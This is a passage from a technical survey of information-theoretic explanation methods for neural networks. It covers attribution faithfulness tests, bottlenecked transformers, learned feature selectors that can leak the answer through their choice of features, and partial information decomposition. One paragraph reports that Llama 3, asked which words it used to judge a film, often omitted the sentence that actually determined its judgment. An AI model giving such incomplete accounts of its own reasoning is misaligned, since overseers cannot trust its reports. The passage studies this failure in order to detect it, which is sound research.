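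Methods can also differ in how much they remove. In some tests for language models, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that such tests favor methods with high average scores. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most established methods kept about 20 or fewer. Random scores therefore appeared to identify sufficient evidence better than every method except the paper's own, which kept 62 words.

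To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m words equals a target share π:

(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

For example, two words with scores of 0.25 and 0.81 would stay in the text 53% of the time on average. With α = 1/2, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.9, and the average is 70%. Every method now keeps the same expected share of words, which makes the methods comparable at each value of π.

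Under this test, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models, as one would hope. But most methods did better than random only when at least half of the words remained. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the most important words incorrectly. They did not test bottleneck attribution, so its advantage in BERT has yet to be checked with this control. The control also equalizes the number of words, not the bits of information, so dropping "the" counts as much as dropping "not".

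### Revealing information gradually

Bottleneck attribution measures how many bits a region supplies, but not whether they support the predicted class or count against it. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, also use noise to control information, but measure changes in the output instead of bits. Their method, Reveal-IG, builds on Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the total change in the output between a blank image and the real one. Integrated Gradients evaluates the network on a series of faded images between these two. An unusual response to any of them affects the scores, even if it has little to do with the real image.

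Reveal-IG starts from noise and gradually makes every pixel more certain. Each pixel has a bell curve with mean μ_i and spread σ_i. At the start the mean is 0 and the spread is 1, which corresponds to knowing nothing about this particular image. At the end the mean is the pixel's actual value and the spread is 0.25. At each step the method samples images from these curves and computes G, the average output. The score of a pixel is the part of the change in G that comes from its own mean and spread:

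a_i = ∫ (∂G/∂μ_i) dμ_i + ∫ (∂G/∂σ_i) dσ_i

The scores add up to the total change in the average output, and each can be positive or negative.

Murphy and Shrestha compared Reveal-IG with seven gradient-based methods on 1,000 images and two networks. Its advantage was largest on tests that use the sign of the pixels' scores. When they inserted and deleted pixels in order of positive evidence, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on ResNet-50 and the next best method scored 0.104. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, Reveal-IG only matched the best competitor. Another test measured the correlation between the scores in a random set of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are removed. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.08. The comparison did not include bottleneck attribution, so it does not show which approach is better.

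Like the Shapley values of the XOR circuit, these scores do not distinguish a joint contribution from separate ones. If X3 and X4 take the values +1 and −1, their XOR corresponds to their product. The average of the product is μ3μ4, so if the method reveals both coins at the same rate, each receives half of the output. A model that averages the two coins gets the same scores when both are +1.

Murphy and Shrestha also note that their noise treats pixels as independent, although neighboring pixels in real images are strongly related. A map for ResNet-50 takes 1.1 seconds, about seven times as long as with Integrated Gradients.

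### A vision transformer trained with bottlenecks

Murphy's 2026 study of vision transformers includes the noise during training. The model, ViT-Tiny, has 12 blocks with three attention heads each. An *attention head* collects information from other patches and adds the result to the representation of the current patch. Patches exchange information only through these heads, because the rest of the model processes each patch separately. Murphy put a bottleneck on the output of each of the 36 heads. Each bottleneck uses the usual noisy code and KL penalty, and a decoder turns the code back into an update for the patch. This version measures the information passed between parts of the model, whereas the distributed bottleneck of Murphy and Bassett measures the information entering it.

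The task was to sort photographs into 100 classes. Murphy first trained two models without bottlenecks as reference points. A model with no attention at all, in which every patch votes independently, reached 69.2% accuracy, and an ordinary ViT-Tiny reached 78.2%. Most of the performance therefore requires no communication between patches. The bottlenecked models covered the range between these two figures:

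- About 0.14 bits per patch, summed over all heads, added one to two percentage points.
- About 1.4 bits per patch added roughly two more.
- With β at zero, the model came within about one point of the ordinary transformer, so the bottleneck's structure seems to have a small cost even without a penalty.

These amounts are KL penalties and thus upper bounds on the information.

Strong compression makes the model much easier to study because few heads stay active. Murphy counts a head as active if its penalty exceeds a small threshold for at least one patch in the test images. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The single active head at β = 10 was in the last block and sent nearly the same update to most patches. Its code effectively used one dimension, so each message amounted to a single positive or negative number.

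The patches with strongly negative numbers tended to belong to repeated patterns. To test whether the head responds to repetition, Murphy chose one random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasted copies of it elsewhere in the same image. The number fell as the copies increased from 4 to 16 to 64. One of the active heads at β = 4 behaved the same way, while another showed no systematic response.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because Murphy formed a hypothesis about the message and then changed the image to test it. But it does not show how the message helps to classify the image. The largest intervention, 64 copies, covers about a third of the 196 patches and makes the image unlike any photograph. The steady increase from 4 copies upwards makes it less likely that the image's unusual appearance alone explains the result.

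Murphy notes that the detailed analysis covers only models with a handful of active heads, and that a wide gap remains between them and models that approach full accuracy. Murphy also notes that the intermediate models may depend on design choices such as the shape of the noise. Each value of β requires training a new model for 1,000 passes through the data. Murphy has not yet tried the method on larger transformers.

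### Explaining a network outside its training conditions

The four-feature example shows why Murphy objects to adding noise only after training. Since X2 always equals X1 in the data, a model that computes X1 OR X2 gives the same output on every real input as one that computes X1 AND X2, which is 1 only if both coins are 1. The models differ when a random coin replaces X2. If both coins were 1, the replacement can change the AND model's output but not the OR model's. If both were 0, it can change only the OR model's output. The post-hoc scores therefore depend entirely on how the models treat pairs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

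These scores are correct, because the two models compute different functions. But training did not determine how they would behave on such pairs, so an analyst should not take the scores to describe how the models handle real data.

In image networks the mismatch is smaller than with arbitrary deletion, since the noise has the right mean and spread for each activation. It still breaks the relationships between activations, because each receives independent noise. Schulz and colleagues point out that the variance of the mixture also generally differs from the original. With equal parts signal and noise, it is half as large. The rise in accuracy from 76% to nearly 100% is further evidence that a network with a fitted bottleneck behaves differently from the network it is meant to explain.

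The maps can still be useful despite this objection. Schulz and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues ran their removal tests on the original networks, without the bottleneck, and removing high-scoring inputs usually had a larger effect than removing inputs chosen by other methods. Such tests have their own problems, but maps that described only the network's reaction to noise would be unlikely to pass them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc methods in general can succeed, but that ordinary training does nothing to ensure that they will.

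When a model has a built-in bottleneck, researchers can also apply post-hoc methods to it and compare the explanations directly. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) did this on artificial data with known relevant inputs. The built-in explanation identified those inputs best in every setting, by a standard measure of ranking quality. The advantage can be modest, since in one comparison it scored 0.689 and the best post-hoc method scored 0.650. The comparison also somewhat favors the built-in method, because the model was trained to work with that explanation.

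Training with a bottleneck avoids the mismatch, but the resulting explanation may not apply to an ordinary network already in use. Even among bottlenecked models, findings from one apply only partly to another. Murphy measured how much information the heads of different models share. The three models trained at β = 10 from different random starting points had very similar active heads, which suggests that the repetition signal is not an accident of one run. The heads were less similar at β = 4 and β = 1, and there were few strong similarities between the four active heads of one β = 4 model and the 14 of a β = 1 model.

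## Explaining a prediction by selecting a few inputs

Noise-based attribution gives every part of an input a graded score. A simpler explanation shows a few features and hides the rest. For example, it might show ten words from a film review that are enough to tell how a model classified the review. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) defines the best such explanation as the k features that carry the most information about the model's output, so the target Y is that output rather than an outcome in the world. The paper's method, L2X, selects features separately for each input, so the words it shows differ from review to review.

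### A learned selector

L2X trains two networks together. The *selector* receives the whole input and picks a set S of k features. The *predictor* receives the values of those features, x_S, with zeros in place of the others, and predicts the model's output. Training maximizes

average log₂ q(y|x_S)

where q(y|x_S) is the probability the predictor gives to the model's output. Adding H(Y) turns this into a lower bound on I(X_S;Y), just as with the decoder of Alemi and colleagues. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single pass, while LIME needs thousands of evaluations of the model.

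A feature is either in the set or out of it, so gradient descent cannot adjust the choice gradually. L2X gets around this with a relaxed choice during training. The selector gives each feature a probability p_i, and the method adds a random number G_i to its logarithm. If G_i comes from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, feature i has the highest sum with probability p_i. Instead of picking this winner outright, L2X gives each feature a share:

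C_i = exp((ln p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ exp((ln p_j + G_j)/τ), summed over j

With τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, two features with sums of 0.5 and 0.3 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. L2X draws k such sets of shares, keeps the largest share for each feature and multiplies the feature by that share. After training, it shows the k features with the highest weights.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews average 231 words, and L2X selected ten words from each. When the network received only those ten words, its classification matched its original one for over 90% of the reviews. People who read only the ten words chose the same classification as the network 84.4% of the time.

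### Adding a price for information

L2X limits the number of selected features but does not penalize the information they carry about the input. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) added this penalty in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*. Their method, VIBI, minimizes β I(U;X) − I(U;Y), where U is the visible part of the input, and setting β to zero gives L2X. They argue that mutual information can distinguish the redundant explanation "great, great" from "great, thought-provoking", whereas a word count cannot.

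The penalty they actually compute cannot tell them apart either. It replaces I(U;X) with

average D[p(S|x)‖r(S)]

where r is a fixed distribution over selections. This measures how strongly the choice of positions depends on the input, and the words at those positions do not enter into it.

In one experiment, VIBI explained a network that recognizes handwritten digits by selecting four of the 49 patches in each image. Its predictor reproduced the network's output for 77.5% of the images, compared with 65.0% for L2X. With relaxed selections, the figures were 94.8% and 95.3%. Bang and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the relaxation, which lets through faint traces of the unselected patches. L2X did better than VIBI, by 69.4% to 66.0%, when the methods selected three five-word phrases from film reviews. On the digits, both methods did worse with six patches than with four, so the results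 are not very stable.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, applied the idea to whole sentences. Here the target is the correct label, and there is no earlier model to explain. The selector gives each sentence a probability θ of being visible, and the predictor classifies the document from the visible sentences alone. The penalty for each sentence is

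θ log₂(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log₂((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

where π is the share of sentences the analyst wants to show. If π is 0.2, a sentence that is certain to appear costs 2.3 bits, one that is certain not to appear costs 0.3 bits, and one with θ = 0.2 costs nothing. As with VIBI, the penalty applies to the choice and not to the text. Paranjape and colleagues point out that always showing everything would make the choice independent of the input without removing any information, so they rely on a low π to keep the selection short.

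A selection can support fairly good predictions while mostly missing what people consider the evidence. On FEVER, a task that involves checking claims against documents, the method scored 84.7 out of 100 for its predictions, compared with 89.5 for a model that used the full text. Its selections scored only 42.7 for overlap with passages that people had marked as evidence. When the training data included such passages for a quarter of the examples, the prediction score rose to 88.8 and the overlap score to 63.9. On articles about medical treatments, the overlap score was just 6.9 when the training data included no marked passages.

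### How a selection can give away the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a jointly trained selector and predictor can succeed without showing anything relevant. The argument has four premises:

1. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the answer itself.
2. It can choose different features for different inputs, so the choice can carry a message. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.
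3. The predictor can tell which features the selector chose, because the hidden ones all have the same fixed value.
4. Training rewards correct predictions, whether they come from the values of the visible features or from the choice.

The two networks can therefore learn a code. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs, which are equally common, and the leftmost and rightmost pixels are black in every photograph. The selector is allowed to show one pixel.

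| Photograph | Pixel shown | Value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Left | Black | Cat |
| Dog | Right | Black | Dog |

The predictions are always correct, although the value of either pixel carries no information about the animal. The whole bit comes from the position.

Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best solution under common conditions. The optimal selector never shows more than one feature if the input determines the target, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes each visible feature. The four-feature example, where Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1, meets these conditions. The selector can show X1 when Y is (0, 0), X2 when it is (0, 1), X3 when it is (1, 0) and X4 when it is (1, 1). The predictor then gets 2 bits from one visible feature, although no feature carries more than 1 bit by itself.

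This also happens in practice. On images of all ten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy by selecting a single pixel from each image, nearly as good as the 97.8% of a network that received the whole image. Jethani and colleagues did not test VIBI, but its penalty is unlikely to prevent the problem. In the cat and dog example, if r gives each pixel a probability of one half, the code adds β bits to the penalty and provides 1 bit of information about the target. The code therefore improves the objective whenever β is below 1, and Bang and colleagues used 0.1.

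The film-review result of Chen and colleagues is more reliable, because the original network read the ten words and had never learned a code through which the selector could signal the verdict. But the selector can still predict the verdict first and then select only the words that agree with it. For a mixed review, the ten words would then omit the evidence for the opposite verdict.

A selection can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan the relevant test, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can include the right scan and omit the troponin level, because the choice of scan already conveys whether the level is abnormal. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, the jointly trained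 methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it always mattered.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a text example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a beer review where the reason selected for a positive verdict was a full stop. They also trained a predictor on random fragments, each a tenth of a review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests it had memorized the fragments rather than learned a code, since a code would also work on new reviews. But Liu and colleagues argue that joint training can strengthen such chance patterns once the predictor relies on them. Their remedy adds a third network that selects text that would make the predictor mislabel the review, and trains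 the predictor to treat that text as uninformative. They report better results than recent methods on six text datasets.

### Scoring a selection with random subsets

According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), L2X measures mutual information only if the predictor's probabilities are the true ones given the values of the visible features. A code violates this condition. Jethani and colleagues restore it with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the features. Each feature stays visible with probability one half, whatever the input, so the choice of features reveals nothing about the input and there is no code to learn. In the cat and dog example, each black pixel appears equally often with cats and dogs during training, so EVAL-X gives each animal a probability of one half.

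A related method, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor of this kind from the start. The table compares REAL-X with L2X and INVASE on handwritten digits. INVASE is another jointly trained method, and it penalizes each visible feature.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

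L2X falls almost to chance, as one would expect if its pixel served as a code. INVASE's drop is harder to interpret, because Jethani and colleagues observed that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, which leaves little room for a code. The drop may instead occur because the evaluator trains on subsets with about half the pixels and is inaccurate for much smaller selections. REAL-X also has support independent of the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays from best to worst, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

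EVAL-X can still reward a selection that reveals the answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a simple method that picks words by how well they match the label the model has already predicted. With ten words per film review, the method scored 83.7% under EVAL-X without examining how the model reached its prediction.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) explain in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* why limiting the number of features makes this worse. In their example, A, B and C are fair coins. Y matches A 90% of the time when C is 1, and B 90% of the time when C is 0. Suppose an explanation may show only one coin.

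- Always showing A provides 0.12 bits about Y, because Y matches A 70% of the time overall.
- Showing A when C is 1 and B when C is 0 scores 0.36 bits under EVAL-X. The evaluator still expects a match 70% of the time, but the selector has arranged for one 90% of the time.

The second selection scores three times as high, even though it hides the coin that determined the choice. Puli and colleagues proved that the highest possible EVAL-X score rules out encoding, but here reaching that score requires showing C as well. When they limited REAL-X to selecting one of four image patches, in every image it hid the patch that determined which picture mattered.

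### Detecting or preventing the code

Puli and colleagues define encoding directly. Let E record whether the selector chose a particular set of features. The selection encodes if E provides information about the target to someone who already knows the values of those features. The amount is

I(E;Y | x_S)

averaged over the selections. It is 1 bit for the cat and dog example and 0.15 bits for the selection between coins A and B. Their measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts α times this amount from the EVAL-X score. With α = 20, the value they used, the coin selection falls from 0.36 bits to −2.6, well below always showing A.

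For any pair of an encoding and a non-encoding selection, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher. But weaker encoding requires a larger α, which also magnifies errors in the estimate. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can give a non-encoding explanation a bad score.

They used STRIPE-X to test explanations by Llama 3, a language model. Each short review used one adjective for a day and one for a film, and a second sentence either left the adjectives in place or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model to list every word it had used to judge the film. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. STRIPE-X flagged these explanations as encoding.

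*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proves that a selection leaks nothing if and only if its probability depends only on the values it shows. The paper's stricter method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. Each step depends only on the values already revealed, and revealed features stay visible. The first choice is therefore the same for every input, which rules out the cat and dog code. With the three coins, SUWR can reveal C first and then A or B, so the explanation needs an extra feature but includes the coin that determined the choice. The distributed bottleneck limits the leak in a similar way, because each encoder receives only its own feature and cannot transmit the values of others.

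In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) keep joint training but make it harder to tell which features are hidden. Their method mixes each feature with a random value of the same feature from the data, instead of replacing it with zero. In the cat and dog example, a hidden pixel would still be black, so the predictor could not tell which pixel the selector had chosen. They list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, which conflicts with the findings of Puli and colleagues.

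The random values do not depend on the visible features, so they can break relationships in the data. In the four-feature example, a random replacement for X2 differs from X1 half the time, which can reveal that X2 is hidden. Ellinson and colleagues argue that such mismatches would be hard for a predictor to exploit, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. They state that drawing the replacements to fit the visible features would guarantee no leakage.

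Even that is not enough by the criterion of Oosterhuis and colleagues. Suppose the target is a fair coin, X1, and X2 is an unrelated fair coin. The selector shows X2 when it equals X1 and otherwise replaces it with a random value. The predictor cannot distinguish the two cases, yet the value it receives for X2 matches the target 75% of the time. Showing X1 in a random half of cases would give the same accuracy, but the explanation would then select the coin that determines the target.

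## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* (PID) divides all the information that the features carry about the target into parts, called *atoms*, according to which features provide it. Bottlenecks and selectors instead withhold part of the input to test what a prediction still needs. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. One of their examples is a group of neurons that respond to a stimulus, where a researcher wants to separate what single neurons reveal from what only combinations reveal.

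### Four atoms and three equations

Two features give four atoms. Either feature can supply the redundant information (Red), only X1 can supply Unq1, only X2 can supply Unq2, and the synergistic information (Syn) requires both. The atoms add up to the familiar quantities:

I(X1;Y) = Red + Unq1

I(X2;Y) = Red + Unq2

I(X1,X2;Y) = Red + Unq1 + Unq2 + Syn

Subtracting the second line from the third gives I(X1;Y|X2) = Unq1 + Syn. Each of the two simple scores for a feature therefore mixes two atoms. The information X1 carries when taken alone, I(X1;Y), is its unique information plus the redundancy, and the information it adds to X2, I(X1;Y|X2), is its unique information plus the synergy.

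The probabilities fix the left-hand sides, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. An AND gate shows how much freedom remains. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 only if both are 1. Y is then 1 a quarter of the time, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits, and the two coins together provide all of it. If A is 0, Y is certainly 0. If A is 1, Y is as uncertain as a fair coin. Learning A therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and A carries 0.311 bits, as does B. The equations become

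Unq_A = Unq_B = 0.311 − Red

Syn = 0.189 + Red

If no atom can be negative, Red can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits. The equations determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is 0.189 bits. This difference is the older measure of synergy that Griffith and Koch criticized.

A decomposition therefore has to define one of the atoms, and the other three follow from the equations. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and find no consensus on which is best.

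### Redundancy as a minimum

Williams and Beer define redundancy. Two features can carry the same average information while being informative about different values of the target, so they treat each value y separately. The *specific information* that X_i provides about y is

I(Y=y;X_i) = Σ p(x_i|y) log₂ (p(y|x_i)/p(y)), summed over x_i

This is the average number of bits by which X_i raises the probability of y on the occasions when y occurs. Redundancy is the smallest amount that any feature provides about each value, averaged over the values:

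I_min = Σ p(y) min_i I(Y=y;X_i), summed over y

In the AND gate, when Y is 1, A is also 1 and raises the probability of Y = 1 from a quarter to a half, which is 1 bit. When Y is 0, A is 0 two times in three and raises the probability of Y = 0 from three quarters to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. The remaining third of the time A is 1 and lowers that probability to a half, a loss of 0.585 bits. The average is 0.082 bits. B provides the same amounts, so

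Red = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311

That leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

In *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, Finn and Lizier (2018) repeat the common criticism that I_min does not distinguish between two features carrying the same information and carrying only the same amount. One of Williams and Beer's own examples shows the problem. It is equivalent to a motor with two switches, each set by a fair coin. One switch turns the motor on or off, the other sets its direction, and the target is whether the motor is off, turning left or turning right. When the motor turns left, each switch raises the probability of "left" from a quarter to a half. I_min treats these equal amounts as shared and finds 0.5 bits of redundancy overall. But the power switch does so by ruling out "off", while the direction switch rules out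 "right". In *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, Ince (2016) therefore argues that the information is unique to each switch. This reading is more natural because neither switch can replace the other.

### Unique information as an advantage in decisions

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts from what a person could do with a feature. A *decision problem* consists of a set of actions and a reward that depends on the chosen action and on Y. X1 has unique information relative to X2 if, in at least one decision problem, someone who sees only X1 can get a higher average reward than someone who sees only X2. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains the idea as a requirement that Alice, who has access to one input, be able to prove that it holds information the other lacks.

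This criterion shows whether unique information exists, but not how much. To get an amount, Bertschinger and colleagues note that the best reward obtainable from X1 depends only on how X1 relates to Y, and likewise for X2. They conclude that unique information should not depend on how X1 and X2 relate to each other. They consider every joint distribution Q that leaves the pairs (X1, Y) and (X2, Y) unchanged, and define

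Unq1 = min I_Q(X1;Y|X2), over all such Q

where I_Q is the conditional mutual information if Q were the true distribution. Conditional information is Unq1 + Syn, and Unq1 is by assumption the same for every Q, so the minimum strips out as much synergy as the two pairs allow. It is zero exactly when no decision problem favors X1. By a theorem of David Blackwell, this happens when one could imitate X1's relation to Y by randomly altering X2.

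For the AND gate, the permitted distributions lie on a line between two extremes:

| A | B | Y | Actual gate | Coins always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

In both columns, A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y is always 0 when A is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when A is 1. The same is true of B. In the last column, A adds no information about Y once B is known, so the minimum is zero. The result is again 0.311 bits of redundant information, 0.5 bits of synergistic information and no unique information.

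The new measure agrees with I_min on the gate because the gate is symmetric. For the motor, only one joint distribution fits the two pairs, and the new measure gives no redundancy, 0.5 bits of unique information for the direction switch and 1 bit for the power switch. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that their measure always gives the least redundancy among non-negative continuous measures that depend only on the two pairs. According to Finn and Lizier, Griffith and Koch started from a different point and reached a synergy measure that gives the same decomposition.

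Ince disputes the assumption that the relation between the features is irrelevant. Suppose the features are two detectors. Half the time, Y is 0 and neither fires. The other half, Y is 1 and exactly one fires, with each equally likely. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gives 0.31 bits of redundant information and no unique information, because the detectors have identical relations to Y. Suppose also that Alice sees one detector and Bob the other, and both guess Y. A correct guess earns 1 point, but Alice can set the stakes and doubles them whenever her detector fires. Bob's detector is then silent, so he wrongly guesses 0. Alice earns 1 point on average and Bob 0.75. Ince takes her advantage as proof of unique information, and his measure gives 0.31 unique bits to each detector and no redundancy.

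This does not refute the theorem of Bertschinger and colleagues, because Ince's reward depends on Alice's detector as well as on Y, and their decision problems exclude such rewards. Their measure compares how useful the two features are when each is used separately. Ince also considers whether the two are informative on the same occasions.

### Measuring each occasion separately

Ince's measure is *pointwise*, meaning that it divides the information on each occasion before averaging. The information that a value x provides about the value y that actually occurred is log₂ (p(y|x)/p(y)). This is negative if x makes y less likely, which Finn and Lizier call *misinformation*. In the AND gate, A = 1 is misinformative whenever Y is 0.

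Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, propose a pointwise measure that is easy to calculate by hand. On an occasion when the features have the values x1 and x2, anyone who knows either value knows that the statement "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2" is true. Makkeh and colleagues argue that this statement contains exactly what the features share, so the redundancy on that occasion is

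log₂ [p(y | X1 = x1 or X2 = x2) / p(y)]

For the AND gate, this gives:

| A | B | Y | Shared statement | Probability of the actual Y, before → after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A is 0 or B is 0 | ¾ → 1 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A is 0 or B is 1 | ¾ → ⅔ | −0.170 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A is 1 or B is 0 | ¾ → ⅔ | −0.170 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A is 1 or B is 1 | ¼ → ⅓ | 0.415 |

The average is 0.123 bits. Ince's measure gives slightly less, 0.415/4 = 0.10 bits, because it counts an overlap only when both features change the probability in the same direction. Only the top row contributes. In the bottom row, each coin provides 1 bit and the two together provide 2, so there is no overlap.

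| Measure | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ince | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Makkeh and colleagues | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

Each row sums to 0.811 bits, apart from rounding, and satisfies all three equations, so no further data about the gate could help us choose between them.

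Pointwise atoms can also be negative on average. Suppose the target is A XOR B and both coins are 1, so the target is 0. The shared statement, that at least one coin is 1, leaves three possible combinations, and in two of them the target would be 1. The statement is equally misleading for the other values of the coins, so the measure of Makkeh and colleagues gives an average of −0.585 bits of redundancy. The equations then give each coin 0.585 unique bits and leave 0.415 bits of synergy. Makkeh and colleagues interpret the negative atom as misinformation, but the decomposition also assigns positive unique information to each coin, even though neither coin carries any information about the target on its own.

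### The lattice for more features

With three features, redundancy and synergy can combine. For example, X1 may provide alone what X2 and X3 provide only together. Williams and Beer write this atom as {1}{23}, listing the smallest sets of features that provide the information. No set on the list contains another, because {12} adds nothing to a list that already has {1}. Three features allow 18 such lists:

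| Atoms | Who can provide the information | Number |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | Any single feature | 1 |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | Either of two features | 3 |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | One feature, or the other two together | 3 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | One feature only | 3 |
| {12}{13}{23} | Any two features together | 1 |
| {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} | Either of two pairs | 3 |
| {12}, {13}, {23} | One pair only | 3 |
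| {123} | Only all three together | 1 |

Mutual information gives one equation for each non-empty set of features, or 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n features. As Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, the number of atoms grows much faster, since it equals the nth Dedekind number minus two.

| Features | Equations | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
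| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 8 | 255 | more than 5 × 10²² |

The number of atoms grows so fast because each atom is a selection of sets of features, and the number of sets roughly doubles with each new feature. Eight features form 70 sets of four. None of these sets contains another, so every selection of them is a separate atom, and these sets alone give about 10²¹ atoms.

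One definition of redundancy is still enough to determine every atom, provided it applies to sets of features as well as to single ones. I_min does. The lists form a *lattice*, an ordering in which one list lies below another if every set in the higher list contains a set from the lower one. Thus {1}{2}{3} lies below {1}{2}, which lies below {1}. The redundancy of a list includes all the atoms below it, so each atom is what remains after subtracting them:

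atom(list) = Red(list) − Σ atom(lower list), summed over all lists below it

The calculation starts at the bottom, where there is nothing to subtract. Suppose the target is X3 XOR X4, and X5 is a copy of X4. No single feature carries information about the target, and neither does the pair {45}, so any list that includes one of these has zero redundancy. The lowest list with nonzero redundancy is {34}{35}, which has 1 bit, so its atom is 1 bit. The lists {34}, {35} and {345} also have a redundancy of 1 bit each, but subtracting the atoms below them leaves zero. The bit is therefore redundant between the pairs {34} and {35}, each of which provides it synergistically.

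Bertschinger and colleagues' measure applies only to two inputs, though each can be a group of features. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that the measure cannot be extended to the full lattice without making some terms negative.

### Atoms of the four-feature example

In the four-feature example, where Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1, the intuitive decomposition has 1 bit in the atom {1}{2}, 1 bit in {34} and nothing in the other 164 atoms.

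Part of this answer follows without choosing a measure, as long as no atom is negative. Suppose X1 is one input and the other three features together are the second. X1 carries 1 bit alone, so Red + Unq1 = 1, and it adds nothing to the rest, so Unq1 + Syn = 0. Since neither Unq1 nor Syn can be negative, both are zero, and X1's bit is entirely redundant. X3 carries nothing alone and adds 1 bit to the rest, so its contribution is entirely synergistic. The two simple scores together are therefore enough to classify each feature correctly, but not to identify which other features it is redundant or synergistic with.

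The full lattice should reveal these partners, but I_min gets them wrong. For every value of Y, X1, X2 and the pair {34} each provide 1 bit. The minimum is 1 bit, so I_min places a bit in {1}{2}{34}, as if X3 and X4 together revealed the value of X1. It places the other bit in {134}{234}. As in the motor example, I_min treats equal amounts of information as the same information.

Grouping the features into two inputs, (X1, X3) and (X2, X4), removes the error. I_min, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure and Ince's measure then all give 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. Makkeh and colleagues' measure gives 0.415 redundant bits and 0.415 synergistic bits, and assigns each input 0.585 unique bits. If the inputs are instead (X1, X2) and (X3, X4), Bertschinger and colleagues' measure assigns each input 1 unique bit, because the redundancy and synergy are now inside the inputs.

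### Two meanings of "information decomposition"

Murphy and Bassett also describe the distributed bottleneck as information decomposition, but it counts bits taken *from the features*, whereas PID divides the information *about the target*. PID's atoms add up to I(X;Y), and the bottleneck's bits can add up to more. For the XOR pair, the bottleneck takes 1 bit from X3 and 1 from X4, while PID assigns a single bit to the pair. For the copies, the bottleneck takes a bit from only one, while in PID the bit is shared by both.

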